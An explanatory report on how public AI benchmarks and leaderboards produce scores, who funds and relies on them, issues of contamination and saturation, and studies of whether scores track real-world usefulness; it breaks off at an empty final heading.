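# Relying on public AI leaderboards and benchmark scores, and whether the scores track real-world usefulness

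## What are AI benchmarks and leaderboards, and how is a score produced?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores or by human votes. People who choose, buy, fund or regulate AI models often rely on these scores and rankings instead of running their own tests. They use them to judge which of two models is better (order), how much a model can do (level), and how fast models are improving (trend). In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) say that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods.

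Benchmarking is older than machine learning. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s, computer buyers ran benchmark programs on rival machines to decide which one to purchase. In the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a similar approach in speech recognition and machine translation. Every team received the same public training data, worked on the same task and submitted its system to a referee for scoring. DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images, and set off the deep-learning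 boom. GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, later became the standard benchmark for language systems. New benchmarks for large language models now appear every few months, on subjects from physics to office work.

### From one task to a published number

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example because Epoch publishes its procedure in detail. The hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Most of the writers are professors and postdocs. Each writer spends some weeks on a small piece of research and then turns the result into a question whose answer a program can check, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

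Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt. The model may reason at length and run Python code, but each run is limited to 30 seconds and keeps no memory of earlier runs. The model has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The answer is a short Python function that returns a number or some other mathematical object. A correct result earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0.

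The prompt, the Python tool, the limits and the rules for retrying after an error make up the harness, or scaffold, which is the software around a model during a test. The grader decides whether an answer is right. For FrontierMath it is a program, but on other benchmarks it is a person or another AI model. Epoch has published two of the 43 problems and computes scores on the other 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points and a score of 97.6% means 40 right answers. Sorting the models by their averages gives the ranking.

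The harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That run used the foundation's standard harness, in which a model carries forward the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% in a second set-up, a "Provider Adapter", the news site EconoTimes (2026) reported.

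Small technical issues can also affect scores, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several from the benchmark's first version. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems, three attempts never finished because of repeated connection failures, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 19%, and solving those three problems would have added another six points. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Two months later it found a fault in its grader for one problem, and regrading gave five model configurations credit for it.

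### Four kinds of public number

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, distinguishes static leaderboards from arenas. Static leaderboards rank models by their scores on fixed tests, such as a FrontierMath percentage. In an arena, visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into ratings. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.

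Composite indices merge many benchmarks into one figure per model. Developers also report results for their own models, usually on launch day. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Because a developer chooses the tests, the harness and which results to publish, its scores may differ from an outside evaluator's on a benchmark of the same name. OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for its earlier model o3 differed from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing time per answer, or a different subset of the problems (180, compared with Epoch AI's 290).

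### How two indices combine many tests

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company in San Francisco, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, uses nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | Tasks | Marking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from simulated business projects | AI judges, using checklists and paired comparisons | 15% |
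| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated office apps | Program checks the end state | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | AI judge; every criterion must pass | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | Tests plus an AI judge | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 command-line tasks | Tests | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks on the command line | Tests | 15% |
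| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | The benchmark's grading server | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 knowledge questions | Accuracy (10%) and avoidance of false answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert questions | AI judge compares with the known answer | 10% |

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Averaging the four gives 26.0, allowing for rounding. The AA-Briefcase result has to be converted first because it is an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1, according to its methodology page. A rating of 1,812,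 the highest at launch, would become 0.656 and add 9.8 points to the index. The company chose these constants and reserves the right to change them.

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at launch with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. Six models shared the nine first places on the component tests, so the total doesn't show which model is best on each test. The total also depends on the effort setting the user chooses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04.

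Totals from different versions can't be compared. VentureBeat reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when the company moved to version 4. The gaps between models also change: the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets others download it) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. A buyer who had used the 3-point gap to judge how much quality they would lose by choosing the cheaper model would have had to reconsider, even though the gap had widened largely because the selection of tests changed.

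The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a different construction, which allows comparison over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope, which is steep when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%.

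A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them, along with the slopes, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their benchmarks. The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Some of those results come from developers' own reports, which may be cherry-picked. Epoch reduces their influence by including results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards.

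The formula's weak point is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede that this is "of course not the case" and defend the assumption as the simplest thing to try. The formula still works fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images.

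In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indices disagreed about which model was best. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The indices' different mixes of tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

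### Who runs the tests, who pays, and what outsiders can check

Artificial Analysis earns part of its income from subscriptions, which cost small organisations $417 a month per seat, and sells custom benchmarking and advice to large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states that providers cannot pay for results, method changes or a listing. Some of the component tests come from companies that sell products in the same field. For example, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode.

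Epoch gets some of its money from the companies whose models it ranks. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and two DeepMind researchers are among the authors, although Epoch AI holds full rights over the index. The developer xAI paid Epoch to run its model Grok 4 on Tier 4, and Epoch published the model's score of 2%. Arena also earns money from developers, who pay for evaluation campaigns, while its voters are unpaid, according to *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra.

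OpenAI funded FrontierMath and received part of it in return, which raises the problem of contamination, where a model is trained on the tasks or answers later used to test it. A contaminated model can score well from memory. The usual defence is a held-out set of test tasks, which the benchmark's owner keeps from the public and from model developers. In the first version of Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no sign of cheating but could easily miss a modest effect.

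Outsiders cannot repeat a test if its tasks or answers are private, and such tests make up 60% of the weight in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The remaining 40% comes from GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests, which anyone willing to pay for the computing can rerun because Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, settings and harness. Epoch's code for the ECI is also public, so anyone can refit the index from the collected scores, but outsiders can try only twelve FrontierMath problems, two of them from Tier 4. Repeating a test exactly may still give a different result, because the developer of a closed model can change the model without notice. Hugging Face warns in its *Leaderboards documentation* against assuming that old scores for such models still hold.

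### Saturation, and the case of FrontierMath

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The S-curve in Epoch's formula flattens near the ceiling, so gains in capability change the score less there. With a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability lifts a model from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to estimate capability from scores. A score of 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark gives a model's ECI to within 4 points, compared with 0.75 points in the essay's more favourable case.

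Epoch designed FrontierMath to resist this. At its launch in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. henry puts the best score at that point at about 5%, while *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 private problems. Epoch's website said AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

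Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. It also solved the one problem no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but this solution was close to his own. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% in a run by Epoch, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

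In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. The token budget had already grown tenfold, so the scores at the start and end of the rise come from somewhat different tests. But even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored about 62% on the old version, so the repairs cannot explain most of the rise.

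Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and index makers keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, in September because it had saturated. It also removed from CritPt the 30 physics problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt and kept the other 40, which lowers every model's percentage without any model getting worse. Epoch next made a benchmark of problems that no human had solved either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open conjectures and a budget of $300 for each, and accepted only proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%, and the other four solved none.

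## Who relies on public scores instead of testing models themselves, and why?

Software developers use public scores to choose a model to build on, and companies use them to choose AI products. AI laboratories include scores in launch announcements, where journalists and investors read them. Laboratories also use benchmark results to judge whether a new model is dangerous. Surveys and interviews suggest that most technical buyers use public scores to decide which models to try, then do some testing of their own before choosing. There is much less evidence about buyers without technical staff.

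### Purchases, publicity and risk

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes how scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports and change requests, became common in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck and reorganises a team so the model can sort incoming bugs. The director does not know that OpenAI, which released the benchmark in 2024, stopped recommending it in February 2026.

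Launch announcements also contain scores that nobody outside the company can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the previous model. According to Ganhotra, the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks.

Journalists often repeat the same figures. In *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, a commentary in Fortune, Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025) complain that media coverage reduces each model's benchmark result to one average, drawn as a dot or a bar. Investors may also rely on benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, states as background that benchmarks heavily influence funding decisions, but does not measure this influence.

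OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI runs these tests itself, but some of the benchmarks come from outside the company. It warns that faulty benchmarks can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

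A buyer wastes money if a score overstates a model's ability, while a safety team may release a dangerous model if the score understates it. Both kinds of error can occur in one benchmark. When OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, it found tests that rejected correct solutions and others that passed incomplete ones.

Safety decisions also depend on a model's absolute level of ability. A buyer with a fixed budget may only need to know which of two models is better, but a laboratory has to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. One policy researcher interviewed for *More than Marketing?*, a Stanford study by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), said that benchmarks that inform policy have to measure absolute capabilities, which is much harder than comparing models.

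### The survey of 100 chief information officers

Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's computing, as evidence that companies now routinely use external scores when choosing a model. The description matches *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in June 2025.

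The firm surveyed CIOs in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers. It asked about budgets, the models in use, where companies hosted them, what buyers looked for and how they judged performance. Wang and colleagues report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as LM Arena (Chatbot Arena) as an "initial filter". They compare this to how software buyers use vendor ratings from the research firm Gartner. Companies still relied on their own benchmarks and on feedback from their developers. One buyer said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback." Ganhotra's summary is fair but leaves out these trials.

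Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the answer because it co-led a $100 million investment in LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, at a $600 million valuation (Bloomberg Law, *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup*, 2025). Midha (2025) announced the stake on the firm's website on 28 May in *Investing in LMArena* and called LMArena's evaluations "the de facto standard". The survey report came out 13 days later and names LM Arena as its example of an external benchmark. Its text does not mention the stake, although a disclaimer links to a list of the firm's investments. The firm invested again in January 2026, in a round that valued LMArena at $1.7 billion (Cooley, *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026).

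The survey may still be accurate, but its finding that large companies consult LM Arena benefits an investor in LM Arena, so it needs independent support. The finding that buyers still run their own trials benefits the investor less, and independent studies support it.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports Andreessen Horowitz's next survey and discloses that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. The survey covers 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A contractor picked them from its own database, not at random. The article reports nothing on benchmarks, but 65% of the companies preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. A model's leaderboard position probably matters little to a company that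 takes the AI product its current software supplier offers.

### Shortlist or decision?

A buyer can use a ranking to make a shortlist of models to try, or to make the final choice. If the ranking is wrong, a buyer who tries several models has a chance to notice during the trial, while one who takes the top model without a trial finds out only after paying for it. Buyers who skip the trial will also tend to expect too much of the model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the top score on a leaderboard is usually too high because first place depends on luck in the test as well as ability. Shortlists can also mislead buyers, because models left off them don't get tested. A good model with a poor public score may therefore never get a trial that could correct the mistake.

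Few independent studies have looked at whether people rely on public scores or test models themselves, and those are small. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in September 2024, most of them researchers, engineers or product staff. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it adopted. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark, and a research scientist who worked on products said he got "very nervous" when colleagues proposed a launch based on one. In academic research, by contrast, a better score was often enough.

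*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) studied 20 teams that had put AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) into real or pilot use. Engineers tried the most powerful models available to them and kept whichever worked best on their own task, though public rankings may have helped them decide which models to try. Their testing was often informal. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. In a separate survey, 74% of the 31 people who answered a question on evaluation said that humans checked their systems' output. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and looked for systems that had reached users, so the study probably missed less careful buyers.

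Sadeghi and colleagues claim more than their data support when they write that all eight of the computer scientists they interviewed treated rankings as "weak priors", or rough starting points for a search. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, which recorded only three as using them to filter models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, so they too depended on others' judgment. Some of those recommendations may have started with a leaderboard, but the interviews could not establish this.

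The clearest sign of people choosing models by rank comes from the City of Amsterdam. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of the city's data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Staff could not connect a score to their own use of a model, and said that seeing raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model. They recognised that this could exclude a model that worked just as well in practice and suited the city better in other ways. The study recorded what staff expected to do and did not observe them choosing. Still, some of them had less technical training than most participants in the other studies, and people with less technical training make many purchasing decisions.

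Usage data provide a check on what people say. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, and on Microsoft's cloud service Azure. (Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, which also sells access to models.) Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores in benchmark data from Artificial Analysis, but handled under 30% of the tokens. Buyers who looked only at scores and prices would have chosen the open models far more often.

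Demirer and colleagues found that developers sent at least 90% of tokens to models that scored well below the best available. Programmers used models with scores close to the highest, while people who wanted translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. Most firms that used several models in a month sent over 90% of their traffic to one, which the researchers read as a sign that firms were experimenting with the others.

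The balance between open and closed models may have changed since. In one week of October 2026, Chinese models, many of them open, handled 79 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models handled 17 trillion, according to *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication TMTPost. The article attributes such choices to cost. But token counts exaggerate the shift in spending, because a cheap model can process many more tokens for the same money. OpenRouter's customers are also not typical of all buyers.

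### Why people delegate

Building a good test takes a lot of time and money. In regulated fields such as insurance, there is often no public data to start from, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had spent months collecting and labelling examples. Coding teams can run a program's tests and learn within minutes whether a change works, but a team whose agent helps doctors get insurance approval may not find out until a patient's approval is delayed or the insurer loses money. Other companies adapt their product for each client, so a test built for one can't be reused for the next. Many of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees were put off by the cost of having people mark answers.

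New models also appear faster than most companies can try them. Demirer and colleagues counted a rise from 253 to 651 models on OpenRouter during 2025, and the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. A company with an automatic test can rerun it on each new model at little cost, but one whose staff read the answers has to pay for their time again. A fair trial may also require new prompts for each model. One executive told Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that their company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, and that switching could take a lot of engineering time.

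Many people lack the skill to design a test or to interpret someone else's. In Amsterdam, even technical staff were unfamiliar with well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One researcher who spoke to Sadeghi and colleagues did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. A ranking is easier to understand, since anyone can see which model is first. This may be why people who distrust or do not understand the scores still find the ranking useful.

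Buyers and researchers often also have to justify their choices to someone else. Hardy and colleagues note that when governments began to buy computers, they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, so they relied heavily on standard benchmarks. Private companies cared more about profit and could use cheaper, less rigorous methods. In the Waterloo study by Sadeghi and colleagues, all three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Some managers may also choose a top-ranked model to protect themselves from blame if a project fails, but these interviews do not establish that.

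### The case for delegating

Building and sharing one good test costs far less than having every company build its own. A shared test also makes results comparable. An academic told Hardy and colleagues that with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing", and that his work would be impossible without benchmarks. A company that tests three models on its own documents learns how those three compare, but it has to run the test again to see how a fourth compares.

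Public tests also get more scrutiny than private ones. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, five software engineers reviewed each doubtful task, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark as a result. Few firms would check their own tests as thoroughly, so similar faults could go unnoticed for years.

The realistic alternative to a leaderboard is often a quick informal trial. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical and most of them daily users of AI. They found that 82% had tested models informally, usually by trying tasks from their own work or comparing answers side by side, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what they expected from its scores. Such trials are hard to reproduce and often too small to rule out chance. If two models are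 equally good, one of them will still win at least seven out of ten comparisons about a third of the time.

The wording of the prompts can also change the result. Itzhak and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, 100 short Python problems, and had AI judges pick the better answer from the point of view of different users. For a beginner, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 on 3% of the problems in their original wording. That rose to 77% when the researchers rewrote the problems as that beginner might have asked them, but only to 6% when the rewrites were not tailored to the user.

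The researchers see this as a reason to tailor tests to the user, since a standard prompt can favour a model that a particular person would not choose. Other people's informal verdicts also call for caution, because they may depend on who those people are and how they phrased the question. AI judges stood in for the users, so the experiment does not show that real beginners would have changed their minds.

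Buyers can also share a test without relying on a general leaderboard. After its interviews, the City of Amsterdam tested more than 30 models for use by Dutch public bodies and published the results. It converted the scores for accuracy and honesty into ratings from 1 to 5 and showed them beside cost, energy use and social bias. Samson and colleagues found that no model was best on every measure, and that better quality consistently came with higher costs and more energy use.

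## What would it mean for a score to track usefulness, and has anyone tested it?

A benchmark score tracks usefulness if models that score higher also give people more help with their work. To test this, researchers need to measure that help outside the benchmark. They can count how often a professional accepts the model's work, time people working with and without the model, ask users whether they are satisfied, or look at business results such as costs and sales. Very few studies have compared scores with any of these measures. As late as November 2026, Hua wrote in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that no earlier study had tested whether models with higher coding scores get more real work done.

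### Measuring usefulness

Each of these outcomes can be misleading on its own. A developer may accept code without checking it, and a consultant may finish a report sooner but write a worse one. Satisfied users may have missed an error, and a company's sales depend on many things besides its AI model.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define utility as the change in what a person can do because they used the system:

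U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measures, such as the quality of the person's decisions or how much they remember later. "Before" can mean the person's ability before they ever used the system, or what they could do without it at the same moment. The choice matters. Suppose a student solves five out of ten problems before a course, nine with an AI assistant during it, and five alone at the end. The assistant helped the student solve four more problems while they were using it, but the student learned nothing that lasted.

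Mondal and Bhardwaj also collected 28 examples of systems that did well on standard measures and badly in use. One, a hospital alarm for sepsis, missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in its maker's own validation. They picked the examples to illustrate the problem, so the collection cannot show how common it is. Some of the systems, including the sepsis alarm, are older prediction tools that have little in common with today's language models.

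The comparison with unaided work can also be calculated. *GDPval* (2025), a test built from paid professional tasks, estimates the time and money experts would save by trying a model first and doing the job themselves if the result was poor.

The number of people using a model is a poor substitute for any of these measures. People may choose a model because it is cheap, familiar, or included with software their employer pays for. They may also lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had used the model for pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fable 5's share of their pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, then recovered to only 27% in the two weeks after access returned.

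Judged by usage, the model had lost two-thirds of its value in under a month, but the developers' output barely changed. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. The 82% figure probably overstates normal use, because it comes from the three days after launch and Hua selected developers who had tried the model then.

### Order, level and trend

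Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a test and complete 20%, 25% and 30% of real jobs. The scores rank the models correctly, so a buyer who picks the top scorer gets the best model. But the scores are far higher than the completion rates, so a manager who reads 80% as the share of jobs the best model can do will expect it to finish 80 jobs out of 100, when it will finish only 30.

Whether the test overstates or understates progress depends on how the gains are compared. In points, the test gain is twice the real gain, 20 against 10. In proportion, the test gain is smaller, because the score grew by a third while the number of completed jobs grew by half. A claim that models are improving "twice as fast" on a benchmark as in practice means little unless readers know which comparison was used.

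In this example, each two-point gain on the test goes with one more job completed in every hundred. If that held, a model with a perfect score would complete 40% of jobs, and the benchmark could not measure further improvement. A buyer who knew this conversion could use a model's score to estimate the share of jobs it would complete. But the buyer would need results from real jobs to find the conversion, and would have to check it again for each new kind of model.

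### Construct and predictive validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast a separate outcome that people care about. A test can have one without the other. A good test of arithmetic may be useless to a buyer who needs translations. A trivia quiz may forecast success at office work because larger models do better at both.

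In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities. If a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they credit it with mathematical reasoning. In a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure.

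Common sense is a good example of how hard the step can be. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need the same ability, such as working out what a speaker implies. They then tested whether commonsense scores, added to model size and general test results, improved predictions of how a family of models left out of the calculation would do on the eight tasks.

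The scores helped predict performance most consistently on two of the eight tasks: keeping track of a character's mistaken belief, and judging whether a story about physical actions is plausible. They hardly helped with sarcasm. Benchmarks of social reasoning were not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks, though they should have been if they measured a distinct social ability.

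Gevers and Daelemans also tried repaired versions of the four benchmarks, with questions removed or reworded to fix known faults. These predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the originals did, so fixing a benchmark's faults does not necessarily make it more informative. The eight tasks are small tests, with between 31 and about 200 questions each. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

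### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

Leaderboards now include economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work. These are worth a separate column only if they add information beyond a general score. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested this in two ways and got different answers.

Zhu took the data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. After dropping models and benchmarks with too few results, Zhu had 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Four benchmarks were economic: GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two tests of customer-service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight covered knowledge, science, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had results on all twelve benchmarks, and Zhu used those for the main tests. Zhu fixed the hypotheses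 and pass marks in advance.

**The structural test** used factor analysis, which looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. If paid work needs a distinct ability, the four economic benchmarks should form such a group after one allows for general ability. There were twelve units of variation to explain, one for each benchmark. A single pattern, in which a model good at one benchmark is good at all of them, accounted for 9.53 units. The next largest accounted for 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random numbers could produce. Zhu therefore kept only one factor, which means the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

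When Zhu forced the data into three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks were tied mainly to the same one. But so was AA-Omniscience, a knowledge quiz, and more closely than either of the customer-service tests. Even this looser analysis gives little reason to think of the factor as an ability to do paid work.

A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu had predicted that removing the effect of release date would cut the factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%, so Zhu recorded the prediction as failed. The margin of error ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

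In the **leave-one-benchmark-out test**, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. Zhu made one set of predictions from the model's average on those eleven benchmarks and another from three factors, which were recalculated each time so that no hidden result could affect the prediction. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would easily produce, so the economic benchmarks passed the test.

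The tests disagree partly because they require patterns of different strength. A pattern counts as a factor only if it stands out from random noise, which is hard with only 96 configurations, but a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. The economic benchmarks may therefore share some information that a general average misses, but too little to count as a separate factor.

The pass is also weaker evidence than it appears. The three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too, and by slightly more on average. This suggests that models differ in more than one way, but not that economic benchmarks are special. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available for the prediction. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four. The three factors' advantage appeared with linear models, which fitted the data best, but reversed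 with methods based on decision trees.

Neither test used any outcome from outside the leaderboard. If all twelve benchmarks overstated what models can do at work, Zhu's results would look the same. Artificial Analysis's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists nine of the twelve as legacy evaluations.

A table of scores that mixes old and new models will tend to put the newer ones on top, which a buyer could have guessed without any test. Comparing models released at about the same time is harder and more useful. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate how AI systems would do on eight benchmarks that appeared after its training data ended. Without sample questions, its estimates ordered the systems little better than their release dates did.

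The choice of benchmarks can change a measured trend even when it barely affects the ranking of models. Zhu built a price index for AI services from benchmark scores, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the index shifted by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

### Comparisons with people's work

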